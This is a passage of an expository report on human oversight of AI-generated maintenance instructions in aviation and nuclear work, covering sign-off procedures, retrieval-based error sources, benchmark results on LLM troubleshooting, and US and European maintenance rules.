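# Human oversight of AI-generated repair instructions in aviation and energy maintenance

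## How a repair is instructed, checked and signed for

Technicians who repair aircraft, reactors, power grids and wind turbines follow written instructions. A repair instruction is one or more steps for diagnosing, removing, fitting, adjusting or testing equipment. In these industries, it normally comes from a manual, bulletin or drawing with an accountable author. Developers now offer AI systems that search and summarize these documents and sometimes write the steps. Many of the newer systems use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text that generate text in response to requests. An instruction counts as AI-generated if an AI system produced its wording, order or content, but not if the system only located an existing manual page.

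Human oversight of AI-generated repair instructions means the people and procedures that can stop a wrong step before it does harm. Most of these safeguards predate AI. Airlines and power plants already have one person write an instruction and another carry it out, and for risky work they add someone else to check. An AI system enters this process at a particular point, so this section first describes the process without AI.

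### An aircraft job

Suppose an airliner lands with a warning from its anti-skid system, which eases the brakes when a wheel starts to lock. The pilot enters the fault in the aircraft's logbook. The entry may give little detail. *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008) describes a study at two US carriers in which maintenance staff complained of entries that said only that a component was "INOP" (inoperative). A technician then works through the troubleshooting pages of the maintenance manual and traces the fault to a transducer, the sensor that measures wheel speed.

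The steps for replacing it begin with the manufacturer, whose technical writers start on the manuals while the aircraft is still being designed. Chaparro and Groff (2001) explain in *Human Factors Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals Phase 1* that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts the manuals as part of an airline's maintenance programme but directly approves only portions of them, such as the Structural Repair Manual. Most airlines then add their own instructions and job cards, sheets that set out one job and leave space for signatures. Manufacturers also issue service bulletins, and regulators issue airworthiness directives, which are mandatory. The manuals, drawings, bulletins and directives that the rules allow a technician to work from are called maintenance data.

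A supervisor issues a work order. The technician reads the relevant pages, replaces the transducer, runs the prescribed test and signs for the steps. Where a mistake could endanger the aircraft, the airline also requires an independent inspection, in which a qualified person who did not do the work checks it once it is finished. Finally, an authorised person signs the release to service, a statement that the work is properly done and the aircraft may fly. Under US rules, the airline is still responsible for the airworthiness of every aircraft it releases, even if another company did the repair.

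Inspectors mostly compare the work with the instruction, so they can catch work that departs from a sound instruction. The Japan Airlines crash of 1985, which killed 520 people, began with such a departure. The repair instructions for the rear pressure bulkhead specified one reinforcing plate under three rows of rivets. The repairers used two plates, so only one row of rivets held the join. According to Hobbs, the aircraft made over 12,000 flights and went through six major checks before the bulkhead failed.

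The comparison helps much less when the instruction is at fault, and the anti-skid job is a real case of this. *Technical Documentation Challenges in Aviation Maintenance* (Avers, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), the proceedings of an FAA workshop, records a repair company executive's account of an Airbus A320 that left the runway because of a cross-wired transducer connector. The connectors were not shaped differently to prevent a mix-up. The job card used "do per" and a manual reference instead of laying out the steps, and it reversed the order in places. Its final test of the system was also inadequate, so repeating that test would not have been an adequate check of the job.

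### A nuclear job

At a nuclear plant, more departments handle the instruction before work starts. Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues mapped the process for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and found more than 130 separate decisions and actions (*Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

A worker who notices a valve leaking around its stem, for example, writes a condition report. Staff screen the report for its significance to safety and plant operation, and open a work order. They then scope the job by determining how urgent it is, what risks it carries, and whether the plant's own people or contractors will do it. Repairing one valve can involve several activities, including putting up scaffolding, stripping the insulation, and setting controls that keep loose objects out of the open pipe.

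A planner then assembles the work package, which contains the instructions, permits, drawings and sign-off sheets for one job. Planners often adapt the package from an earlier job of the same kind. Radiation protection staff take part if workers may receive a dose, chemistry staff if the work affects plant chemistry, and security staff if it breaches a barrier. Supervisors approve the package, as do engineers if the work could affect a safety function, though exactly who signs varies by plant. Schedulers then set a date and assign the crew.

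On the day of the repair, operators isolate the valve and tag it so that nobody can pressurise it by mistake. The mechanics follow the package and mark each step as they complete it. Some packages contain a hold point, where work must stop until a named person has checked it and signed. For example, an inspector might look inside the valve for debris before the mechanics close it, because the inside will not be visible once the job is finished. Afterwards, staff test the valve, and the plant's licensed operators accept it back into use. This acceptance serves the same purpose as an aircraft's release to service.

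Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that planning the work costs $7.79 million per reactor unit per year, while carrying it out costs $4.45 million. The higher cost of planning explains much of the interest in giving the planner's job to AI.

### Why technicians need the page, and why they avoid it

US rules require technicians, however experienced, to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or others that the FAA accepts. Technicians also need the manual because some of their work is new to them. Hobbs cites an analysis of line maintenance, the work that keeps aircraft in daily service, in which staff spent 15 to 20 per cent of their time on work packages they had never done before.

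Even a familiar job may differ from one aircraft to the next. Every instruction has an effectivity, meaning the exact models, serial numbers or configurations to which it applies. Avers and colleagues point out that a repair shop is likely to hold different instructions for each aircraft in the hangar, even when all of them are the same type, because the documents depend on the owner and the registration. An instruction can therefore be accurate but not apply to the aircraft the technician is repairing.

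Aviation manuals are also very long. Boeing estimated that all the manual pages published in 1998 would make a stack about 103,000 feet high. The manuals share a numbering scheme in which three pairs of digits stand for system, subsystem and unit, and a technician who knows it can go fairly directly to a chapter. Keyword search in a digital manual is less dependable. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a part that one manufacturer lists as a washer and another as a spacer; a search for "bolt" returns far too many results.

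Even the right manual chapter does not cover the whole job. The A320 anti-skid task drew on 62 manual references, 11 service bulletins and an airworthiness directive. Together they weighed 6.25 pounds on paper, and the technician had to read through them to find out which parts applied. Manufacturers also keep revising their manuals. By 2012 Boeing could deliver changes almost in real time, which keeps the manual current but can leave printouts and private notes out of date. In a survey that Hobbs reports, about half of airline maintenance staff had used a "black book", an informal notebook of maintenance data, in the previous six months.

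Technicians complain more about the usability of manuals than about their accuracy. *Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report* (Chaparro, Groff and colleagues, 2002) collected 377 responses, mostly from staff of major airlines, who rated the manuals as accurate but hard to use. The report cites earlier research in which information was a factor in about 38 per cent of maintenance errors. Incorrect data contributed to only a small number of those cases. Far more often, the technician had not consulted the information, had misunderstood it or had preferred another method. The FAA's *Maintenance Human Factors to Support Risk-Based Decision Making and Maintenance Safety Culture*, a set of slides on research in fiscal year 2022, attributes 40 to 80 per cent of maintenance-related events, depending on the source, to failure to follow procedures. That range is too wide to give a good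 estimate of the true rate, but even its lower end is high.

Some evidence casts doubt on the technicians' view that the manuals are accurate. An FAA inspector told the 2012 workshop that his group reviewed about 1,200 packages of manufacturers' instructions a year, nearly all at a desk without watching anyone try the procedure, and found errors in almost every project. The survey asked about manuals already in use, so both reports may be true. If the technicians are broadly right, a tool that finds the correct page faster addresses the manuals' real weakness without changing their text. A tool that writes new text may produce instructions that are easier to read, but it puts accuracy at risk, which is the one thing technicians say the manuals do well.

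The time technicians spend searching the manual is less certain than the usual figure suggests. Ha and colleagues write that technicians spend 20 to 40 per cent of their time searching for information in the manual, and they credit Hobbs. Elsewhere in the paper they give the same range for "consulting maintenance information" and credit Avers and colleagues. Hobbs's 2008 overview, probably the work they had in mind, gives 25 to 40 per cent for "dealing with maintenance documentation". That is broader than searching, since technicians also fill in records and sign off tasks; Hobbs remarks that they hold a pen for nearly as long as a screwdriver. He attributes the number to the FAA without a reference, and gives no method, sample or date. The figure is reasonable support for the claim that documents take up a large part of the working day, but it can't be used to estimate how many hours a better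 search tool would save.

### Five ways for an AI system to take part

"AI-assisted maintenance" covers activities that put very different demands on the person checking. The anti-skid job illustrates five of them.

| What the AI system does | On the anti-skid job | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Locates a page | Finds the manual page for replacing the transducer | Revision and effectivity of that page |
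| Summarises it | Cuts the page down to a short list of steps | Whether a step, value or warning has gone missing |
| Combines pages | Merges manual, bulletins and directive into one card | Every source, any conflict between sources, and the order of the steps |
| Infers a step that no page states | Adds a test to tell the left sensor's wiring from the right | Whether the step is technically sound, and who may approve it |
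| Proposes a diagnosis with a repair | Blames the transducer and writes out its replacement | Whether the transducer has failed at all, and then the steps themselves |

The need for checking grows from the top of the table to the bottom. When the AI only locates a page, the technician still reads the manufacturer's own words. A summary can be checked against one original, but a combined card for the A320 job would have to be checked against more than seventy. An inferred step has no original, so someone needs both the engineering knowledge to judge it and the authority to add it to the maintenance data. Technicians fill small gaps themselves, such as the size of a socket, because manuals usually leave out common tools, but adding a tightening torque or a functional test requires that knowledge and authority. A proposed diagnosis may be wrong even if every step matches the manual, and the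 technician may then replace a healthy part and send the aircraft out with its fault.

This ordering is based on reasoning about what the checker has left to compare, not on measured error rates. It ranks kinds of output without considering how much damage a mistake could do. Finding the wrong page for a flight control can matter far more than misdiagnosing a reading lamp.

Products move along the scale easily. Ha and colleagues first built a tool for the manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft, that only returned pages for the technician to read and interpret. They then passed the top five pages to a second model, which wrote an answer. This made the output an AI-generated instruction, although to the user the change looks like a convenience added to a search box.

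In the nuclear study, reviewing documents, generating text and extracting structured data from documents offered the largest potential cost savings. In 2024, Al Rashdan and colleagues judged that the methods for all three were not yet fully validated or ready for deployment. They considered methods for comparing and classifying texts closer to ready, though the savings would be somewhat smaller.

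### What "human in the loop" means

A human in the loop is a person who must accept, change or reject the AI system's output before it takes effect. A person who only monitors is in a weaker position, because the output takes effect unless that person steps in. For example, if an AI system drafts work packages for a nuclear plant and a planner must sign each one, a planner who is ill or overloaded delays the job. If the planner only monitors the drafts and removes doubtful ones, every draft goes through when the planner is ill or overloaded.

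Approving each output takes working time, and optimistic savings forecasts leave little money for it. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that AI could save $7.72 million of the $7.79 million spent on planning per reactor unit each year. They assigned human time to each step and judged what AI could take over; no plant has achieved this saving. If the estimate is right, the remaining $70,000 or so would pay for very little human reading at a plant that handles thousands of work packages a year.

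Oversight also depends on who approves the AI-generated instruction. When a planner approves it before issue, it is then read by a technician who had no part in the approval. But when a technician beside the aircraft asks a tablet for the steps, the same person approves the instruction and carries it out, and an independent inspector may see only the finished work.

A required signature does not guarantee that the signer paid attention, even without automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking. In an Australian survey that Hobbs cites, over 30 per cent of licensed aircraft maintenance engineers said they had signed off a task before it was complete. He also describes a 1991 accident at Eagle Lake, Texas. One shift had removed screws from the tail of an Embraer Brasilia, a small airliner, and left no record of the unfinished job. The next shift signed the aircraft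 back into service without knowing the screws were missing. Part of the tail came off in flight, and 14 people died.

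## How AI systems produce repair steps and where errors enter

Whoever signs for an AI-generated instruction needs to know which mistakes to look for, and those depend on how the system produced the text. An LLM can answer a maintenance question from its training alone, but its training data may not include the manual for that aircraft and cannot include revisions issued after training ended. Developers therefore usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds relevant passages and the LLM then answers from them. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of AI models on civil aviation maintenance, describes RAG as the dominant approach in practical use.

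Such a system can mislead a technician even when most of it works as designed. In an invented example, a technician is refitting the fuel pump on a light aircraft whose manual covers two engine variants. On variant A, the pump's mounting bolts take a torque of 225 inch-pounds. This aircraft has variant B, whose smaller bolts have a limit of 160. The technician types "fuel pump mounting bolt torque" into a tablet and receives the answer "225 inch-pounds (page 412)". Page 412 does give that value, but only for variant A. The technician tightens the bolts to 40 per cent above their limit.

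### From the manual to the answer

Someone first has to load the manual. In a text-based system, software extracts the words from each page, using character recognition if the page is only a scan. This can lose information that the layout conveyed. The software may separate a torque value from its column heading, or discard the line at the top of every page as clutter. In the invented case, the discarded line held the effectivity, "variant A only", so the system now stores two pages about fuel pump bolts that differ in one number, with no record of which engine each belongs to.

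Loading a manual also ties the system to that edition. The Cessna 172 system that Ha and colleagues built uses a manual dated July 2007, and they point out that someone must process the manual again whenever the manufacturer revises it. An old edition does no harm in a research test, but a system in a hangar that missed an update would keep answering from superseded pages, and its answers would read the same as before.

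The software then splits the documents into pieces, because the LLM will receive only a few of them. A cut can fall in the middle of a procedure. Ha and colleagues stored each page as an image, which keeps tables and drawings intact but puts a cut at every page break. Their manual's instructions for the GIA63, an avionics unit, begin on page 333 of the file, break off for two figures and resume on page 336, which carries a caution about fitting the unit into its rack. When the researchers asked for that caution, the system returned page 333, another relevant page and three that only mention the GIA63, but not page 336. The researchers knew the caution existed, but a technician who asked only how to install the unit could receive the steps without it and see no sign that anything was missing.

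Next, the software indexes the pieces. It converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. The Cessna system uses a model called ColQwen2, which divides each page image into small patches and computes an embedding for every patch. It does the same for every token (a word or part of a word) in the technician's question. The score of a page is then

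score(question, page) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

where qᵢ is the embedding of the question's i-th token and pⱼ is that of the page's j-th patch. For each token, the software finds the patch that matches it best, and it adds up these best matches. The pages with the highest totals go to the LLM.

A page can score highly on this formula because it contains the right words, even if it applies to the wrong aircraft. In the invented case, the pages for both variants contain "fuel pump", "mounting bolt" and "torque", so a trivial difference in layout could put the page for variant A first.

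Embeddings also capture topics better than facts. Zhang and colleagues tested eight embedding models, and the best scored 87 out of 100 at grouping passages by manual chapter. But none assigned more than 33 per cent of fault descriptions to the right aircraft system, and none answered more than about 32 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly. The sample question in their paper has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

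Drawings are hard to index because they contain few words. Ha and colleagues asked which figure shows the installation of the GRS 77 (a unit that senses the aircraft's attitude and heading) and the positions for calibrating its magnetometer. The system returned pages of text about the GRS 77. The right drawing was titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation" and contained neither "GRS 77" nor "magnetometer". The manual also restarts its figure numbers in each chapter, so an answer that cites only "Figure 201" could refer to a drawing in any chapter.

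To measure retrieval, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an LLM made by Anthropic, write 400 questions with answers from the 961-page manual. Two specialists in aircraft maintenance research and two certified technicians who had worked on the Cessna 172 reviewed the questions and rewrote any that were unrealistic. The table shows how often the system retrieved the right page.

| Type of question | Right page ranked first | Right page in the top five |
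|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagram | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| Caution or safety note | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Specification | 77.5% | 100% |
| All questions | 69.0% | 93.4% |

Overall, the right page was missing from the top five about once in fifteen questions (elsewhere, the paper gives the overall top-five figure as 92.87 per cent). The perfect result for specifications, such as torques, may overstate how well the system would handle technicians' questions, because Claude wrote the test questions from the manual, which probably brought their wording closer to the page than a technician's shorthand would be. The researchers also did not ask Claude for questions whose answers differ between variants, so a system with a perfect score could still make the fuel pump error.

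The LLM then writes the answer. The Cessna system gives the question and the top five pages to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that can read images. The model did well when those pages included the right one. When asked for the torque on half-inch steel tubing, it correctly gave 450 to 500 inch-pounds and cited the table and column.

The system did badly on the removal of a VHF radio antenna. The retriever missed page 337, which contains the procedure, but found the drawing on page 338. GPT-4.1 wrote five steps from the figures it had. In the manual, the technician sets the master switch to OFF, removes four screws, and then pulls the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect its cable. The AI-generated instructions omitted the switch and had the technician disconnect the cable first. They also included steps for a gasket and leftover hardware, which are not in the manual's procedure.

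When the manual page is missing, an LLM can answer only from its training. Zhang and colleagues tested a range of LLMs on 7,969 multiple-choice questions without giving them manual pages. The best model answered 68.87 per cent correctly. It reached 82 per cent on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320, but no model reached 60 per cent on the Hawker 800XP, a much less common business jet. An LLM's answers without the manual are therefore likely to be least reliable on unusual aircraft, where the technician may also have the least experience.

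Finally, the system cites a source. In some of the published Cessna answers, GPT-4.1 refers to "Image 1" or "the first image", meaning the first of the five pages it received. A technician could not find that page in the manual unless the tablet also displayed the retrieved pages. In the fuel pump case, the citation is accurate because the LLM copied the number correctly from page 412. A technician who opens that page finds 225 there and may take it as confirmation. A technician in a hurry may not open the page.

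Ha and colleagues scored a sample of 100 written answers with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. The average of 87.20 per cent measures this similarity, not the share of answers that were correct. A correct answer about tubing scored 86.6 per cent, while an answer about towing scored 87.8 per cent even though it added a step missing from the reference, pushing the aircraft by its wing struts. Replacing 160 with 225 in an otherwise correct sentence would probably change the score very little. Each answer took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost less than one US cent, so speed and price are unlikely to hinder adoption, but it is much less clear from this test whether the answers are safe to follow.

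### Which errors show in the text

Some of these errors are easier to see than others. The table considers a technician who has only the answer on the screen.

| Error | Where it usually enters | What a technician could notice from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated revision | Loading | Nothing, unless the answer displays a revision date and the technician knows the current one |
| Wrong variant | Loading or retrieval | Nothing, if the value is plausible for both variants |
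| Warning cut off from its step | Splitting | Nothing, unless the technician already expects a warning there |
| Lost figure | Indexing or retrieval | Often a reference to a drawing that the screen does not show |
| Invented value or step | Writing | Sometimes an implausible number, or a part that the aircraft does not have |
| Steps missing or reordered | Splitting or writing | Sometimes an order that is physically impossible |
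| Real step for the wrong situation | Writing | A poor fit with what the technician has seen on the equipment |

The last column is a judgement, not a measured detection rate, and it depends on who is reading the instructions. An experienced technician would probably notice that the antenna instructions omit switching off the power, and might suspect that the cable is out of reach until the antenna comes away. A trainee might discover the cable problem only at the aircraft and might never notice the missing power step. The torque of 225 inch-pounds would look normal to both.

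A technician reading only the generated text can mostly notice just the errors that clash with what they already know. To catch the rest, they need to read more of the source than the cited line. They have to check the effectivity and the revision, and look at the pages before and after in case the procedure continues there.

### Tools that the manual does not name

The Cessna system is supposed to give technicians only what the manual contains. Its successor, described in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026), also suggests hand tools that the manual doesn't name. Ha and Islam built it for the Lycoming IO-360-N1A, a piston engine. The engine manual includes steps for removing a bolt but doesn't give the wrench size. The parts catalogue gives the bolt's diameter, and a standard sizing table gives the matching wrench size. A quarter-inch bolt, for example, needs a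 7/16-inch wrench.

The researchers worked through this chain themselves for the tasks in the manual and stored the results in a lookup table. GPT-4.1 still writes the procedure from the retrieved pages. Software then looks for the manual section and task named in the answer and adds the matching tools by a fixed rule.

The manual does not state the wrench sizes, so people inferred them in advance and stored them in a table. An engineer could check the whole table once before anyone used it. If an LLM inferred the sizes anew for each question, someone would have to check every answer. However, one wrong entry in the table would recur in every answer that used it.

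Ha and Islam tested the software with eight questions. It listed the right tools for six. For the other two, the list was incomplete because the software treated a general question as a request about one particular task. When asked about cleaning, for instance, it listed the tools for one cleaning task and omitted those for the crankcase.

One of the six correct tool lists accompanied a faulty procedure. The steps for removing a cylinder continued past a page break, and the system missed the continuation but still listed the correct tools. A technician could easily assume from the correct list that the procedure was complete. Eight questions are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

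The tool rules also do not account for whether the technician can reach the bolt or needs an extension, and they give only approximate sizes for slotted screwdrivers. The resulting mistakes do limited harm if the technician notices that the tool does not fit before forcing it. Inferring a torque value would be far more dangerous, because an ordinary torque wrench will apply whatever value the technician sets, even if it is wrong.

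### Reports that the procedure does not cover

During troubleshooting, a technician may report something for which the written procedure has no branch. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tests what LLMs do in that situation. It uses 1,676 maintenance conversations that an LLM wrote from 50 of a consumer manufacturer's flowcharts, which cover faults in equipment such as conveyor belts and robotic placement systems. In half of the conversations, everything the operator reports matches a branch of the flowchart. The other half repeat those conversations with extra remarks that match no branch. Each tested model received the whole flowchart and an instruction not to suggest a step if the operator's observation matched nothing in it.

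The ten models chose the right next step in 70 to 85 per cent of ordinary turns. When a remark fell outside the procedure, they invented a step in only 2.2 to 8.6 per cent of cases. More often, in 15.7 to 67.4 per cent of cases, they named a real step that the remark did not justify, an error Gil de Avalle and colleagues call forced mapping. Software that only checks whether a step exists in the procedure would miss all forced-mapping errors.

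Forced mapping was most common when the operator's remark resembled the procedure. The rate ranged from 24 to 78 per cent when the operator described a symptom for which the flowchart had no branch. For unrelated questions, such as where to find the lockout procedures for a safety audit, nine of the ten models had rates of about 10 per cent or below. Technicians who use the manual's vocabulary may therefore be more likely to receive a step that does not apply.

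The errors also carried over to the next turn, when the models chose the right step only 1.0 to 9.1 per cent of the time. The operator's lines were scripted and did not respond to the bad advice, so a technician who objected might get the model back to the right steps sooner. A prompt that explicitly offered abstaining as an option reduced forced mapping in the three models that already abstained most, but 9.0 to 11.6 per cent remained.

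Some of the failures are debatable. In one published example, the flowchart asks whether a part sits correctly on its insert, and the operator replies that it does, but that the insert has a crack. A model that moves to the next step has some justification, because the operator answered the question, but it ignores the crack. An LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the responses and agreed well with human reviewers on a sample of 100. Most of the disagreements were about whether a response really selected a step, so the rates of forced mapping are less certain than the rates of invention.

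The conversations are synthetic and are about factory equipment, so the percentages may not carry over to an aircraft or a turbine. The test also gave every model the correct procedure, whereas a RAG system first has to find it, so the results don't include retrieval errors.

### Correct steps after a wrong diagnosis

The CAMB tests include 50 real troubleshooting histories from Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 aircraft, and one shows how hard diagnosis can be. A weather radar displayed storms in a clear sky. Mechanics replaced the control panel and transceiver, then found burn marks at the antenna and replaced the antenna and its drive unit. Crews reported radar trouble twice more within nine days. Mechanics traced the last fault to a transceiver by moving the transceiver to another aircraft, where the fault reappeared.

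Zhang and colleagues gave the LLMs each history up to a certain point and asked for the next likely causes. For the harder questions, they also provided relevant technical knowledge. The best model scored 58 out of 100 and the worst scored 26.

Finding the right entry in a fault isolation manual, which tells mechanics how to trace a fault, also proved difficult. The models received a fault or manual entry with a description and had to decide whether the two belonged together. Scores ranged from 42 to 87 per cent. The researchers built the set with three wrong pairs for every right one. If the models saw the pairs in that ratio, a program that always answered "no match" would score 75 per cent. Eight of the thirteen model configurations scored below that.

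Plants often have specialised diagnostic software, and developers now propose adding an LLM that weighs that software's output alongside sensor readings and records. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven LLMs in this role on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. The 150 simulated runs were either normal or had one of five faults. Each LLM first diagnosed a run from a numerical summary. It then saw the same summary with the diagnosis of a specialist tool, a simple statistical classifier trained on other runs.

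| Who makes the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| LLM alone (average of seven) | 64.67% |
| LLM with the specialist tool's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist tool alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between the LLM's and the tool's answers | 92.76% |

The tool helped the LLMs, but the combination did 5.9 percentage points worse than the tool alone (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 12.0). In 295 cases the tool was right and the LLM had been wrong, and the LLM still gave a wrong answer in 140 of them. The opposite error was less common, with the LLM abandoning its correct answer in 15 of the 99 cases where it had been right and the tool wrong.

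The models responded to the tool very differently, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97 per cent of the tool's useful corrections but kept only 3 of the 12 correct answers that the tool contradicted. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers that the tool contradicted but accepted none of the tool's 15 useful corrections. It was already as accurate as the tool, so adding the tool did not improve its accuracy.

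Instructing the LLMs not to defer automatically to either source reduced the correct answers they abandoned from 15 to 6, but increased missed corrections from 140 to 161. Restating their earlier diagnosis made them even less likely to change their answers, and accuracy fell to 72.2 per cent.

Kim's prompt may have contributed to this by describing the tool's diagnosis as background information and not as physical evidence, which could have led the LLMs to discount it. He also chose a tool that made enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative, so the gap could differ at a real plant. But the result does not rest on one dataset, since the combination clearly beat the better of its two sources in only one of 22 comparisons on vibration data from bearings.

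The person approving a repair may not be able to tell from the LLM's explanation that its diagnosis contradicts a diagnostic tool's. A work package might call for a new valve, for example, when the tool had correctly traced the fault to a sensor. The planner could check every step against the valve manual and find nothing wrong. To catch the error, they would also have to see the tool's original diagnosis.

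### What newer models may change

The LLMs in these tests differ in age, and many are no longer current. The Cessna and tool-suggestion studies both appeared in 2026 but used a model from April 2025.

| Study | LLMs tested | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues; Ha and Islam | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Twelve, including o3-mini, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and several Qwen models | September 2024 to July 2025 |
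| Gil de Avalle and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Qwen3 235B and 30B, Mistral Small 24B, GPT-OSS 120B, Nemotron 3 Super | 2024 to 2026 |
| Kim | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8 | 2026 |

Newer models will probably make fewer of the errors that came from gaps in the LLM's knowledge or from misreading a page. The CAMB scores are a poor guide to a late-2026 model's knowledge of the Hawker 800XP. A stronger model given only the antenna drawing might also detect that it had no procedure and decline to write one. Developers can add software that restricts the wording or checks the output with any model.

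Some models can now take in a whole manual at once, so it no longer has to be split between pages. Ha and colleagues still prefer retrieval because the user can see which pages the answer came from. They also found typographical errors in the questions and answers that Claude produced from the full Cessna manual.

Newer models do not reliably abstain when a procedure stops applying. In the flowchart test, Llama 3.3 from 2024 abstained correctly on 81 per cent of the remarks the flowchart did not cover, more than any other model. The two Llama 4 models from 2025 did so on 66 and 39 per cent. The worst result, 27 per cent, came from Qwen3 30B, which reasons at length before it answers.

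More reasoning did not clearly solve the diagnostic problem either. Kim reran four of his seven models at a higher reasoning setting. Their accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points without the tool but by only 2.2 points with it, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. With the tool, they still averaged 4.2 points below the better of the two sources.

A better model also cannot use information that the system never gives it. If the software keeps the effectivity line on page 412 during loading, a good model could ask the technician which engine the aircraft has before it gives a torque value. If the software strips that line from both fuel pump pages, no model can tell from the pages which value belongs to which engine, so whoever prepares the documents has to prevent that error.

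## Who is responsible in aviation maintenance

In the fuel pump example, a regulator investigating the overtightened bolts would start with the technician who used the wrong torque value, the person who signed the release, and their employers. Maintenance rules in the United States and Europe give duties to all of them, but not to a firm that only supplies them with software.

Regulators wrote most of these rules before AI systems could draft a repair step. The rules depend on what the technician did and whose data the technician used, so they still apply to AI-generated instructions.

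### Acceptable and approved data in the United States

The central US rule is section 43.13 of *Part 43—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It requires mechanics to use the manufacturer's current manual or other methods acceptable to the FAA, and to leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered one. The methods in an airline's own maintenance manual also count as acceptable unless the FAA notifies the airline otherwise.

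Airlines have considerable control over the text their technicians follow. The FAA's *Performance Rules* (2023), a non-binding advisory circular, explains that an airline may adopt the manufacturer's manuals as its own, write its own instructions, or combine the two. The airline can usually change an instruction without asking the FAA first, as long as it follows its own procedures and can trace the new method to accepted standards. If the FAA later notifies the airline that a procedure is unacceptable, the airline must stop using it until they settle the matter.

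An instruction can be acceptable even if nobody at the FAA has read it. Data counts as approved only after the FAA, or someone with delegated authority, has reviewed and formally approved it, for example by letter or stamp. An airline needs approved data, whatever its source, for every major repair before the aircraft returns to service. Even a letter stating "no technical objection" does not count as approval, so an AI system's assurance that a repair is approved would not either.

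A repair is major if doing it badly might appreciably affect the aircraft's strength, weight, balance, performance, engine operation or handling. Part 43 gives examples, such as splicing a skin sheet or repairing damage of more than six inches in any direction in load-bearing metal skin. The list may not be complete, so the airline has to classify each repair itself. A repair is also major if it does not follow accepted practices. Under that wording, a mechanic who used an AI system's novel method on a minor part could make the job a major repair.

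The FAA also separates step-by-step instructions from technical data, such as drawings, materials, dimensions and test results. "Remove the four screws" is an instruction, and the material of the screws is technical data. An airline that changes technical data must provide evidence that the aircraft still meets the airworthiness standards. A torque value is harder to classify, though it resembles the design information that the FAA counts as technical data. An LLM can change a step and a value in the same sentence, and a reader may not notice that the new value needs an engineer's analysis.

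In the United States, only certain certificate holders may do maintenance and approve the aircraft for return to service (the US term for release to service). Mechanics, repair stations and airlines can all do this within limits. A helper without a certificate may also work under a mechanic who watches as much of the work as necessary and is available in person, so an AI assistant on a tablet cannot replace that mechanic.

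Airlines keep maintenance records under their own operating rules. Other maintenance records must describe the work or refer to acceptable data, and must name the person who did it. The approver then signs, and the signature releases the aircraft only with respect to that work. The eCFR does not require the record to name the author of the steps, so an investigator reading it might never learn that an AI system had drafted them.

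### Changing an instruction under Part-145

In Europe, the main duties fall on the maintenance organisation. Part-145 is the part of EU aviation law under which companies gain approval to maintain aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes it with guidance. The United Kingdom kept a version with the same numbering when it left the EU, but the two texts can now change separately.

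*145.A.45 Maintenance data*, a UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rule, requires a maintenance organisation to hold and use current data that applies to the aircraft or component. The organisation must copy this data accurately onto its work cards or refer precisely to the task in the manual. Software may generate the cards, but the organisation must protect them against unauthorised alteration. It must also divide long or complex tasks into clear stages, so some rearrangement of the manual's text is normal.

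If staff find an instruction inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous, the organisation must record the problem and notify the author. It may modify the instruction, but only under a procedure in its exposition, the document that describes how the organisation works. It must show that the change gives an equal or better standard of maintenance, and must inform the author. It may change how a task is carried out, but not the engineering design of a repair.

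Under the UK CAA's guidance, *AMC1 145.A.45(d) Maintenance data*, staff who propose a change to an instruction should demonstrate it in practice to compliance monitoring staff, who then approve it. The organisation keeps a record of the whole process. The guidance allows a modified instruction only when the new way is more practical or efficient, the original steps cannot achieve their purpose, or the technician needs alternative tools or equipment.

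A demonstration would probably have revealed the wrong order of steps in the AI-generated antenna instructions, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong torque value, because a technician can apply one without any sign of difficulty.

Part-145 also limits what individual staff may decide. According to the guidance in EASA's *Annex II (Part-145)*, planners should understand that they have no authority to deviate from the maintenance data. Certifying staff, who sign the release, should be able to judge whether work is ready for release. According to the rule summary in Sofema's *145.A.50 — Certification of maintenance*, the release certificate confirms that the work followed Part-145 and the applicable maintenance data. A signer who knew that the technician had followed a faulty AI summary could not honestly confirm this.

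EASA's *145.A.75 Privileges of the organisation* gives the maintenance organisation the right to issue the certificate, although a person signs it. EASA's *Part-145*, a page of answers to common questions, explains that a subcontractor's employee may sign if the maintenance organisation has authorised that person. The certificate is still issued under the maintenance organisation's approval. The signer also needs a personal licence for work on an aircraft, but not for work on a component in a workshop.

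### Quoting, rewording or adding a step

In the anti-skid job, the AI system might display the manual's own steps for replacing the transducer. The technician would then be working from permitted data under both sets of rules, as long as the page is current and applies to that aircraft.

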